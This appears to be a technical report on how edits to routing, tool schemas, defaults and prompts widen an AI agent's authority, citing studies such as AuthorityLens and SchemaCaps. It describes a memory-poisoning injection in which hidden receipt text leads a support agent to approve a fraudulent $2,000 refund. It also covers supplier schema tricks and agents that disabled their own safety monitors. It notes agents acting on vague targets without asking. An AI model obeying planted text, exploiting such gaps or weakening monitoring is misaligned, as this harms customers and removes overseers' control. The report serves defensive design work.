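The arrow has to stay in the graph unless software enforces the condition that the route is only for billing disputes. The refund agent decides what counts as a billing dispute, and a customer can describe almost any complaint as one. If the harness passed on only an order number and a category from a fixed list, the customer would have much less influence over the accounts agent. Enforcing a $50 limit on corrections in the ledger's own software would also reduce the possible damage, but the same limit in the accounts agent's prompt would be no firmer than the refund agent's $100 limit.

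The result also depends on which arrows existed before. If the refund agent could already hand cases to the accounts agent, and edit C only rewords the description of when to do so, the graph doesn't change. The edit may still change the agent's behaviour by affecting how often it uses the route.

The case is harder if the supervisor could already send requests to the accounts agent. Then a path already ran from the customer to the ledger, through the refund agent and the supervisor, so the search finds no new one. But after the edit, a person no longer has to pass the request on. The graph doesn't show this difference because it is built on the assumption that everyone along a path cooperates.

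### Combining allowed calls

Suppose the staff let the refund agent read their private notes on each order. The inclusion test correctly labels the edit an expansion, but the witness it returns shows only one new kind of call, reading a note, which an approver might think harmless. The witness doesn't show the more serious outcome, which is that the agent, because it can already email customers, could now send them the staff's remarks about them.

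*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes such harms to the combination of authorized actions. In one scenario, a customer sends a support agent a receipt containing tiny text. The text tells the agent to remember that refunds above $500 for a certain user need no verification. The agent saves this to its long-term memory and handles the ticket normally. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs show only a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second.

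In graph terms, a memory that persists between sessions adds an arrow from the agent to the memory and another back, so earlier customers can influence how the agent treats later ones. A list of permitted calls might record only that the agent can now save notes.

SEAgent, a defence that Ji and colleagues built, records each run as a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, and checks it for forbidden paths rather than forbidden individual calls. One rule blocks `send_email` if the path to that call includes a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. The agent may still use either tool without the other. SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks its designers ran.

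However, SEAgent permits any path that none of its rules match, so it protects only against combinations that somebody has anticipated. When a rule requires it to consult the user, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent exception to the rules. A user who chooses this to get through a task is editing the agent's configuration in a way that expands its authority.

### Whether a right can ever leak

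The search for edit C was easy because the arrows stayed fixed during the search. In many systems, however, participants can create files, start new programs and give each other rights, so a reviewer has to consider every sequence of such changes. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether an algorithm could always do this.

An access matrix represents a system's permissions as a table, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a list of basic operations: entering or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object.

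A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. This counts as a leak even if the command immediately deletes the right, because a program could read a file in between. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li give an example in which Alice owns one file and nobody has the right to read anything. One command lets a subject create a file and own it, so the table of access rights is unsafe for "own". Another lets a file's owner give someone the right to read it, but only if the owner already has that right. Since nobody starts with the right to read, nobody can acquire it, and the table is safe for "read".

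Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every set of commands and every starting table. They showed that the commands can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape, and its rights to itself represent the symbol written there. Ownership links each cell to the next, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each command carries out one move, creating a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide safety in general.

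Harrison and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out deciding whether a particular permission system, or a whole class of them, is safe. Safety is undecidable even for some individual sets of commands, and Harrison and colleagues show how to construct one by imitating a universal Turing machine. But for other sets it is easy to decide, as the example with Alice shows.

Whether the question is decidable depends on what the commands can do. If each command performs only one basic operation, an algorithm can decide it. If commands can't create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, like the comparison of policies with wildcards. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976, presented a specific system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. The main result of the 1976 paper still holds, but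 Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired two errors in the paper, one in a proof about single-operation commands and one in an argument about leaks to a particular object.

A table is trivially unsafe if an owner may share a file with anybody. To make the test useful, Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting from the table the subjects trusted not to misuse their rights, then asking whether the right can still spread among the rest.

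### Rules that make the question easier

Designers can avoid the hard cases by restricting how rights spread. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, groups permissions into roles. According to *Using RBAC Authorization*, users can create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, over at least the same part of the cluster. A similar rule covers assigning roles. Administrators can make exceptions by granting permissions called `escalate` and `bind`.

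Apart from those exceptions, the rule makes it easy to see whether a permission can spread by grants within a group of users. If nobody in the group holds it, nobody can make the first grant. This is true however many users and roles the group creates.

But the rule covers only grants. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that a user who may start programs in one section of the cluster can run them under any service account (an identity for programs) there. The user gains that account's access, and can also get passwords and keys stored in that section, without anyone changing a role. A user who can edit a section's labels may be able to loosen the security policy that applies to it. Wildcard permissions also cover types of object that don't exist yet, so installing an extension can expand them.

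Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar problem, because customers often give a service a role to use when it acts for them. AWS gives the example of Alice, who isn't allowed to use the storage service S3 but could get another service to use it on her behalf by passing that service a role with S3 access. AWS therefore requires a separate permission, `PassRole`, to pass a role, and administrators can restrict it to approved roles and services. AWS also advises them to make sure the roles a user can pass grant no more than the user already has. Administrators have to write this limit into the policy themselves, whereas Kubernetes enforces its limit on grants automatically.

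The shop could apply the same principle to routing by requiring anyone who adds a route to the accounts agent to have permission to change the ledger. The person who maintains the refund agent's prompt probably couldn't then make edit C alone.

### Measuring who has to take part

None of these methods shows whether a person must agree before something happens. AuthorityLens, the framework from Chen and colleagues, measures this by starting from outcomes, such as the deletion of a particular file. An outcome's participants are the people and models whose actions or decisions it may need, including a user who approves a request, an agent that carries it out and a model that reviews it.

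For each outcome, the researchers look for minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can bring the outcome about but couldn't if any member left. In their banking example, a case handler with no access to payments can't compensate a client, so there is no such coalition. If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a minimal sufficient coalition. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer has to approve them, the coalition is the handler and the reviewer together.

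Let *X* be the full list of outcomes and *X*c the outcomes that are possible under a configuration *C*. Let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest group that can bring about outcome *x*. Chen and colleagues define two measures of the whole system:

system authority = |*X*c| / |*X*|

authority separation = the sum of *m*(*x*) over *X*c, divided by |*X*c|

Giving the handler direct access to payments raises system authority. Requiring the reviewer's approval then raises separation and leaves system authority unchanged.

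They also score each participant. Let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that includes participant *p*. Then

authority of *p* = the sum of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over *X*, divided by |*X*|

A participant who can bring about an outcome alone scores 1 for it, one who needs a partner scores 1/2, and one who belongs to no minimal coalition for that outcome scores 0.

The researchers compiled a list of 599 outcomes, called Agent-599, and used it to compare 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The list includes 146 outcomes about files and their contents, 99 about developing and releasing software, and 57 about identity and access. The researchers read the source code of specific versions to work out each participant's rights, carried out the operations in controlled environments, and checked whether a smaller group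 of participants could have produced each result. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the study shows what an approval makes possible, not how often people approve.

The last column of the table, derived from their counts, gives the number of outcomes possible without any contribution from the user.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Separation | Possible without the user |
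|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 | 318 |
| Codex Auto | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 | 597 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 599 |
| OpenCode Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 537 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 537 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 | 79 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 | 79 |
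| Gemini Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 | 170 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 | 170 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 | 545 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 | 545 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 | 69 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 | 69 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to those possible in the other modes, changing a password and activating a group membership. The larger difference is that the agent no longer needs approval. In Ask mode, 279 outcomes require the user's approval as well as the agent's action. In Auto mode, a reviewing model called Guardian takes the user's place. With Full Access, the share of outcomes that the agent can bring about alone rises from 53% to 100%.

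The Plan modes in OpenCode and Gemini have very different effects. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the ordinary file-editing tool but leaves the agent a command line, and the agent can still bring about all 537 outcomes available in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which cuts the number of possible outcomes from 552 to 76. A single command line gives access to databases, network programs, software-building tools and much else, so the number of tools on an agent's list is a poor guide to its authority.

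A helper agent's stated role is also a poor guide to its authority. OpenCode's main agent can delegate work to a helper called Explore, whose role is to look through code. Explore's authority score is 0.896, the same as the main agent's, because it can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini's Investigator helper scores only 0.115 without model review, because it can only read. Chen and colleagues call the OpenCode pattern replication, meaning that a new agent holds the same authority as an existing one and neither needs the other's agreement. By contrast, turning on model review in Gemini's Yolo mode reduces the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the agent then needs the reviewer for almost everything.

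If the researchers missed a way to bring about an outcome, the figure for system authority is too low or the figure for separation is too high. All outcomes count equally, however harmful, and a careful human reviewer counts as one participant, just as a careless model does.

### When an edit only removes an approval

Chen and colleagues conclude that Full Access concentrates authority rather than expanding it. Under this report's definition, switching from Ask to Full Access is an expansion because it adds two outcomes, but those outcomes are hardly the main reason to worry about the switch. If the switch added no outcomes, would removing the user's approval still count as an expansion?

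Whether the change expands authority depends on whose authority the reviewer is measuring. The change makes 281 outcomes possible for the agent alone, but almost nothing changes for the user and agent acting together. Harrison and colleagues advise deleting trusted subjects before testing for a leak, which suggests that the reviewer can leave out the person whose approval is at issue and check what everyone else can bring about.

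Let *R*(*C*, *S*) be the set of outcomes that some group made up entirely of participants in *S* can bring about under configuration *C*. An edit from *C* to *C′* is an expansion for *S* if *R*(*C′*, *S*) contains an outcome that *R*(*C*, *S*) doesn't. The last column of the table gives the size of each set when *S* is everyone except the user.

In Codex, Ask and Auto have identical system authority and separation, because replacing a human reviewer with a model doesn't change the number of participants. But the number of outcomes possible without the user rises from 318 in Ask to 597 in Auto. Full Access adds only two more, so almost all the loss of the user's control happens in the switch to Auto. In Gemini, the number rises from 79 in Default to 545 in Yolo, and turning on model review doesn't lower it.

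The same test also works when the supervisor could already contact the accounts agent. If we leave out the supervisor, the customer had no path to the ledger before edit C but has one afterwards, so the edit expands authority.

Removing an approval can expand an agent's authority even if users rarely refuse. Chen and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that people accept most permission prompts. For a user who accepts every prompt, removing them might barely change what the agent does. But the few requests people refuse may still be important, and users can't refuse a request they never see. If removing an approval never counted as an expansion, the shop could take the supervisor out of every refund decision without triggering a review.

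Counting these edits means more reviews, including for trivial changes such as letting an agent read its own project files without asking. The extra work seems reasonable, since the team has to approve each such change only once. The person giving up the approval should see a list of the outcomes that will no longer need it. For a Codex user switching from Ask to Auto, that list has 279 entries.

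## Changed tool definitions and defaults

Edit D lets `send_email` attach a file. The shop's staff might not make this edit themselves, because many agents use tools written by outside suppliers. A supplier can release a new version at any time, and the agent may then be using a tool that has the same name as the one somebody approved but works differently.

Suppliers often provide such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The supplier provides a program called an MCP server. The client, part of the agent's harness, requests a list of the server's tools and receives each one's name, description and schema. It then forwards the model's tool calls to the server. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month.

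The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Servers that support notifications should tell subscribed clients when the list changes. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. However, *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) points out that the specification neither requires nor suggests that clients ask for consent again when a tool's definition changes.

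Such changes are common. In the servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%.

### Updates that break nothing

Developers usually judge an update by whether it breaks anything. If [*S*] is the set of calls that a schema *S* accepts, a change from *S* to *S′* is backward compatible when [*S*] ⊆ [*S′*], so that every old call remains valid. A change is a narrowing only if [*S′*] ⊆ [*S*]. A backward-compatible update that changes the set of accepted calls therefore adds calls to it.

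*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool `execute_command` took a command and a time limit, and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument, which accepts any string and selects the program that interprets the command.

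Every old call still works, but a rule about `command` now controls less than it did. `Remove-Item notes.txt` fails in the bash shell, which has no such command, but deletes a file in PowerShell. A user who had blocked bash's deletion commands would have had no reason to block `Remove-Item`.

Edit D works the same way. The agent could already email a customer any text it had seen. After the edit, it can also send any file the email program can open, including files that none of the agent's other tools can read. If the shop has a formal rule that allows `send_email` when the recipient is the address on the order, the unchanged rule now allows more calls, because it doesn't mention attachments and so permits all of them.

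The email program is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it opens whatever file the agent names. If customers mostly need invoices, the staff could instead add an argument that attaches the invoice for a given order. That would still expand the agent's authority, but by much less.

### Which arguments carry authority

Ameur and colleagues built SchemaCaps to decide whether an approval should remain valid after a tool's schema changes. They call an argument authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it executes something. Examples include `target_project_id` in a GitLab server and `webhookUrl` in a server for Firecrawl, a web-scraping service. Search filters, page numbers and free text are not authority-bearing.

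The client can keep a list of which arguments carry authority and which are harmless. SchemaCaps treats any argument missing from the list as carrying authority, so without a list it treats every argument that way. It never relies on the server for these labels, since a malicious supplier could give a dangerous argument a harmless-sounding name.

Argument names are unreliable even when nobody chose them to mislead. The researchers tried a program that uses names to identify which arguments carry authority. A quarter of the arguments it flagged didn't carry authority, and it found at most 60% of those that did. In a staged test, a deployment tool that had accepted only the value `test` for its `env` argument began to accept another value. The name-based version allowed the change because `env` matched none of its patterns.

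The cautious treatment of unlisted arguments also covers a gap in the definition. A refund's amount doesn't obviously determine the target, destination, account or method of execution, but it may be the most important argument for the shop. If the staff followed the definition literally when writing a list, they might mark `amount` as harmless, and SchemaCaps would then ignore an increase in the maximum refund.

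SchemaCaps compares two schemas using each argument's effective value, which is the value given in the call, if there is one. If the call omits the argument, the effective value is the schema's default. If the schema has no default either, SchemaCaps records a special value, distinct from an empty string or an explicit null, to show that the server sets the argument.

Let *V*(*S*) be the set of combinations of effective values that the authority-bearing arguments can take in calls that *S* accepts. It also covers any arguments that the schema accepts without declaring them. A change from *S* to *S′* is non-amplifying if

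*V*(*S′*) ⊆ *V*(*S*)

The definition uses combinations because checking each argument separately can miss a change. Suppose `read_order` accepts an order number or a customer's email address, and requires at least one. An update removes that requirement. Each argument could already be omitted, so neither has gained a new value. But a call can now omit both, in which case the server determines whose order to return.

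### The re-approval rule

When a server publishes a new version of an approved tool, SchemaCaps makes the following checks in order. It suspends the tool at the first failure and asks the user what to do.

1. It suspends the tool if the server's identity has changed.
2. It suspends the tool if someone has relabelled one of the tool's authority-bearing arguments as harmless.
3. It suspends the tool if the server has stopped marking it as read-only, or has started marking it as destructive or as reaching outside systems.
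4. If the schema is the same as before, it keeps the approval. An update that changes only the description passes here.
5. It suspends the tool if the old schema contains conditions that link arguments, as in the `read_order` example, or refers to a definition that the program can't find. The later checks, which take arguments one at a time, wouldn't be reliable.
6. It suspends the tool if the new schema accepts undeclared arguments that the old one rejected.
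7. For each argument that the client hasn't marked as harmless, it suspends the tool if the argument is new, has become optional, newly accepts null or has a different default. It does the same if an argument has disappeared that was previously required or had a default, or if it can't confirm that the new values all lie within the old ones.
8. If nothing has failed, it transfers the approval to the new schema and adds a signed entry to a log.

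The user can approve a suspended tool, tighten the rules on its use or refuse the update. The user isn't asked about an update that only narrows the schema, even if it breaks old calls. For example, if the shop began requiring a written reason for every refund, old calls without one would fail. The agent may then fail at some tasks, but it can't do anything new.

Ameur and colleagues used a proof checker to show that a series of silent updates can't expand authority if no single update does and the labels stay fixed. The proof doesn't cover the program that checks each update. They tested that program by generating 55,003 calls from silently accepted new schemas, and the corresponding old schemas accepted every call.

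In step 7, a new argument triggers a suspension only if the old schema rejected undeclared arguments. JSON Schema, the format that MCP uses, accepts them unless the schema's author forbids them. A supplier could exploit this by first removing the prohibition and later declaring an `attachment` argument. A check of the later update alone would find nothing new, because the schema already accepted a field of that name. SchemaCaps stops this in step 6, when the supplier removes the prohibition.

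But if `send_email` accepted undeclared arguments when the shop first approved it, edit D would pass without a warning. By the definition, the shop had already approved every extra argument, even though the email program used to ignore them. Such open schemas aren't unusual, and the Model Context Protocol specification uses one in its main example, a weather tool. Before relying on a check like SchemaCaps, the shop should make its tools' schemas reject undeclared arguments.

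### When the default changes

A changed default can alter calls that the agent already makes, whereas a new argument has no effect until the agent uses it. For example, `send_email` might have an optional argument, `include_notes`, that adds the staff's private notes on the order. It defaults to false, and the agent never sets it. If an update changes the default to true, the same call will send the notes to the customer.

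The schema accepts exactly the same calls before and after this update, so comparing accepted calls doesn't detect the change. The update also meets the definition of non-amplification, because true was already a possible value and the set of effective values hasn't grown. SchemaCaps still suspends the tool in step 7, and this extra caution seems right. The update resembles a prompt edit because the agent could always have sent the notes but now does so in practice.

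If an update removes a default, an omitted argument no longer has a known value, and the server sets one instead. The same happens if an update removes a required argument altogether. An earlier version of SchemaCaps did not account for this. In a test on 600 artificial changes, 330 of which amplified authority, it silently accepted 27 of the 330. Of those 27, 24 involved a removed argument that had been required or had a default. The corrected version accepted none of the 330, and none of 333 amplifying changes in a second test.

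Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found consequential defaults in widely used servers. If an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository without specifying whether it should be private, version 1.3.0 requests a public one and version 1.4.0 a private one. Microsoft similarly changed a default in its Azure server so that new resources would no longer be open to the public network.

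Both updates made the tools safer, but rolling back to the older version reverses the change. Kim and Kang had a model write calls using the definition from GitHub's version 1.4, then replaced all running servers with version 1.3 before releasing the calls. Every delayed call produced a request for a public repository.

Asking a person to approve the call doesn't prevent this, because the text of the call stays the same. In another experiment, a tool's default recipient changed while a call was waiting for permission. In all 12 delayed calls, the new default took effect instead of the one the model had seen.

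Stating the value explicitly is a simple precaution. When the call specified a private repository, both versions of GitHub's server requested one. A harness could fill in all the optional arguments before it shows a call to the approver, so the approver sees what the call will do.

Kim and Kang propose a more elaborate solution that ties each call to the tool version the model was given and allows a replacement only if its effects on that call are acceptable. In a small comparison, their system completed three calls that remained private under the replacement and blocked three that would have become public. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six calls.

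Many defaults don't appear in the schema. According to Desktop Commander's release notes (*github wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*), the version that added the `shell` argument also added a `defaultShell` setting. Changing this setting alters every call that omits `shell`, but the schema stays the same, so SchemaCaps can't detect the change. The agent can change the setting itself with the `set_config_value` tool, which also sets the lists of blocked commands and permitted folders.

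### A study of 604 releases

To find out how often updates widen real tools, Ameur and colleagues installed 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The servers were either official reference servers or popular third-party ones. They compared each release with the next one in their sample and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's schema had changed.

Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those widened something, though many of the widenings were probably unimportant. The name-based program flagged 84 changes as adding or widening an authority-bearing argument. Human review confirmed 66 of these and found 10 that the program had missed, for a total of at least 76.

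That total depends on people's judgement of which arguments carry authority. Two of the researchers independently labelled 176 arguments and agreed on 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.67, which is usually considered substantial. Most of the disagreements were the 25 cases in which one of them answered "unsure", and they directly contradicted each other in only four. A third researcher settled the disagreements. All three wrote the paper, and they had discarded an earlier round of labelling because they had interpreted authority too structurally.

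All 84 flagged changes came from six third-party servers, and two of them accounted for 62. One, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The other, which tracks software errors, added an argument for a regional web address to 15. The flagged changes made up 14.5% of the compatible ones, but the figure ranged from 3.5% to 25.2% when the researchers repeatedly resampled the servers. The study shows that such updates happen, but it can't show how common they are across MCP servers in general.

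It also compares the cost of different rules for deciding when a user must approve a changed tool again:

| Rule | Change that triggers a request | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | Any change to the schema, title or description | 2,004 |
| Pin the schema | Any change to the schema | 1,197 |
| Plain inclusion | The new schema may accept a call the old one rejected | 693 |
| SchemaCaps, no labels | A possible widening of any argument | 645 |
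| Compatibility | An old call may stop working | 617 |
| SchemaCaps, name-based labels | A possible widening of a flagged argument, or of the undeclared arguments accepted | 413 |

The compatibility rule requires almost as many approval requests as SchemaCaps without labels, but for different changes. It asks the user when an update might break something and accepts all 412 compatible widenings without asking. SchemaCaps without labels catches all 412 and makes 28 more requests. With name-based labels, SchemaCaps makes fewer requests but misses some of the changes that matter. Each rule would also require approval for the 907 tools that servers added during the study.

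Without labels, SchemaCaps made 645 requests. Forty were for official servers, or about one for every eight updates, and 605 were for third-party servers, or about 2.7 per update. With this many requests, users may start approving them without reading. Ameur and colleagues didn't test how many of the requests real users would find unnecessary.

Pinning does have one advantage in that it catches changes to a tool's description. SchemaCaps ignores these, even though the description guides how the model uses the tool.

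### What existing clients check

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products, including clients, development kits and scanners, as of September 30, 2026. They built a server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session, removing a restriction on which files the tool could read and adding a `webhookUrl` argument, but keeping the same name and description. They tested four of the products against this server and relied on source code or documentation for the other four.

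None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked the user to approve the widened tool again. The official MCP kits for TypeScript and Python passed the new definition along silently, although developers could add their own check. Vercel's AI kit can report that a tool has changed, but only if the developer turns this feature on, and it doesn't distinguish a widening from other changes. The scanner mcp-scan compared only descriptions, so it gave no warning.

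VS Code attaches an approval to an identifier derived from the tool's name, so the approval survives any change to the tool's schema. Claude Code also matches permission rules to tool names, according to its documentation. The researchers couldn't determine what Claude Desktop or Cursor does.

Users can't easily check for changes themselves either. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) notes that the MCP registry, a public directory of servers, doesn't keep versions of tool definitions. Someone who looks up a server there can see that its description or web address has changed, but not that one of its tools has gained an argument.

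### Changed behaviour behind the same schema

A server can also change what a tool does without changing its definition. Neither SchemaCaps nor pinning can detect this, because both check only what the server publishes. When Ameur and colleagues staged such a change, the attack succeeded under every rule they tried.

Kim and Kang give two real examples. An older version of the reference server for Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, misread an argument as a command option and created a file. The patched version rejected the same call. In DBHub, a server for databases, read-only mode failed to block a call that changed data. A later version fixed this. In both cases the relevant tool definition looked the same before and after the fix, so a user about to reinstall the faulty version couldn't detect the problem by comparing definitions.

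Comparing the server's version number can also miss changes, because a server may pass requests to an online service that changes independently. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a system that sends tools the same test calls at intervals and compares the responses. Seven tools gave different responses in every test from 22 days onward, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same. One of the seven returned a reading of current conditions, which is supposed to change.

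ProbeID can also refuse tools whose responses have changed. When its developers tested this on 59 tools, it refused three of the seven that had changed and accepted the other four, three of which had only one recorded test call. Even with more test calls, this method could detect only changes that affect the chosen calls. A supplier could hide a change by leaving the responses to ordinary requests unchanged.

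### Browser and phone permissions

Web browsers already ask for approval when an extension, a small add-on program, expands its permissions. According to Chrome's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission. Firefox asks before installing the update and keeps the old version running if the user refuses, as Extension Workshop's *Requesting the right permissions* explains.

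Similarly, an MCP client could keep enforcing the old schema after a compatible update and reject calls that use the new arguments. The new version still accepts every old call, so the user would keep a working tool while deciding whether to approve the change. This wouldn't protect against changed defaults or behaviour, because the new version would still be handling the calls.

The browsers' checks can miss new access if their lists of permissions are incomplete. Firefox, for example, gives no warning about access to cookies, so an update can add it silently. Firefox has also mistaken a reduction in access for an expansion. *revisiting permission prompt for firefox extensions* (2017) describes an extension whose developer replaced its access to all websites with a list of about 200 domains. A test version of Firefox treated the list as a request for new permissions. After a user complained,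 the developer considered restoring access to every website to avoid such prompts. Comparing what the two versions allowed would have shown that the update reduced the extension's access.

On Android, one approval can cover too much because Google sorts app permissions into groups. SecurityWeek reported experts' concern that once a user had accepted one permission in a group, an update could add others from the same group without asking. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (2020) examined 2,865,553 app releases and found that more than 17% of apps had requested new dangerous permissions that the system granted in this way. The apps used over 56% of those permissions. MCP clients that attach approval to a tool's name create a similar problem, because approving the tool once covers any arguments the supplier adds later.

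### A list of allowed tools that doesn't restrict anything

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with programs for it to run. The skill's author can include a field called `allowed-tools`. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this field lists tools the author has approved in advance, although its name suggests a restriction. In at least one major agent, the field removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available.

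Suppose the refund agent's harness asks a supervisor to confirm each refund. The staff install a refund skill that lists only `issue_refund` as an allowed tool, expecting this to stop the agent from sending emails while it uses the skill. If the harness pre-approves the listed tools but doesn't block others, the agent can still send emails, and it no longer needs the supervisor's confirmation to issue a refund.

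Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose settings they could read, only 770 listed any allowed tools. They compared each list with what the skill's files appeared capable of doing, excluding access to credentials because the lists can't express it. They judged that 59% of the lists omitted something the skill could do and 39% included something it didn't need, with some doing both. Only 22% matched.

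These figures are approximate, because language models inferred the capabilities from the files and Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, also took part in the study. The two kinds of error have different consequences. If the list leaves out a tool, it misleads anyone who reads it as a full description of the skill, but the agent still has to ask before using that tool. The user loses that chance to refuse when the list includes a tool the skill doesn't need. A reviewer should treat every tool added to the field as removing an approval step.

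## When new wording changes what the agent takes as authorized

Edits B and E change only sentences that the model reads. The refund agent keeps the same three tools, with the same schemas, defaults and credentials, so comparing its permissions, routes or tool definitions before and after either edit would show no difference. But the model infers what the staff want partly from the prompt's wording, so either edit could lead it to treat more actions as authorized.

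New wording can widen an agent's instructed scope in several ways:

| Change to the text | Before | After | What the agent may now take as authorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes a limit | "Issue refunds of up to $100." | "Issue refunds." | A $400 refund |
| A condition becomes a goal (edit B) | "For larger refunds, ask a supervisor." | "For larger refunds, resolve requests promptly." | A $300 refund without a supervisor |
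| A noun loses its qualifier (edit E) | "Email only the customer named on the order." | "Email only the customer." | An email to whoever is asking |
| An exception becomes general | "The courier lost order 5120, so refund it without a return." | "Refund lost orders without a return." | A refund to anyone who reports a lost parcel |
| A sentence moves to a place the model ranks higher | A note on one order says "refund in full if scratched" | The system prompt says it | A full refund for any scratched item |

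### Edit B: from a condition to a goal

After edit B, the prompt still tells the agent to issue refunds of up to $100. For larger refunds, it now tells the agent to resolve requests promptly.

One reasonable reader would say that the $100 limit still applies. The prompt no longer offers a way to approve a larger refund, so the agent should resolve a $300 request quickly by turning it down or offering $100. Another would say that $100 was only the point above which a supervisor decided. The staff removed the supervisor to speed things up, so the agent should now decide about the $300 itself.

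The two readings give opposite answers about whether the edit expands authority:

| | Most a customer can get without a supervisor | Most a customer can get if a supervisor helps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | $100 | $500 |
| After, if the $100 limit still applies | $100 | $100 |
| After, if the agent now decides | $500 | $500 |

On the first reading, the edit narrows the agent's authority because it closes the only route to a refund above $100. On the second, it expands what the customer and agent can do by themselves.

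The second reading is more worrying because a goal such as promptness gives the agent a reason to continue, whereas a condition specifies when to stop. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes agents that weakened monitoring during routine coding jobs. They may have followed ordinary instructions too eagerly, though OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

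### Edit E: which customer?

"The customer" could be short for "the customer named on the order", in which case edit E changes nothing. The prompt is about orders, each order names a customer, and a staff member tidying the text might have thought the extra words unnecessary.

But customer support workers also use "the customer" to mean whoever has contacted them. Suppose someone who received a lamp as a gift writes in to ask for the order details. Under the original wording, the agent could email those details only to the buyer. Under this second reading of the new wording, it could send the buyer's address and the lamp's price to the person asking. It could no longer email the buyer while handling that request, but the edit still expands the agent's authority because it adds a recipient.

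The `send_email` tool accepts any address, so nothing would stop the message. If the harness required the recipient to be the address on the order, the agent might still misread the prompt, but the email wouldn't go out.

### Agents often guess

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of an instruction matters. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do, while the tools, files and correct action stayed the same. The agents ran without asking anyone to confirm their actions.

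Vague targets caused the most harm. In runs where the agent acted, it changed something it shouldn't have 9.6% of the time when the instruction identified the target exactly, and 75.1% of the time with the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The share of these runs in which the agent did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% to 8.6%. The agents could have asked which object the user meant, but the share of all runs in which they acted fell only from 70.9% to 59.5%.

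Vague statements of intent mattered less, raising the share of runs with a wrong target from 31.9% to 50.4%. The potential for damage hardly mattered, as agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect shared or production systems.

These results suggest that an agent faced with two possible customers will often choose one and continue. However, "the old one" is much vaguer than "the customer", so edit E would probably have a smaller effect than the most extreme wording in the experiment.

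The results are also discouraging for edit B. Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, because "which branch?" is easy to ask, but vaguer intent didn't consistently lead to more questions. Edit B replaces an instruction to ask with a goal that doesn't suggest any particular question. Its effect would also depend on the model. DeepSeek-v4 stopped to ask in 1.7% of runs, compared with 38% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the same edit might lead one agent to pay and another to check first.

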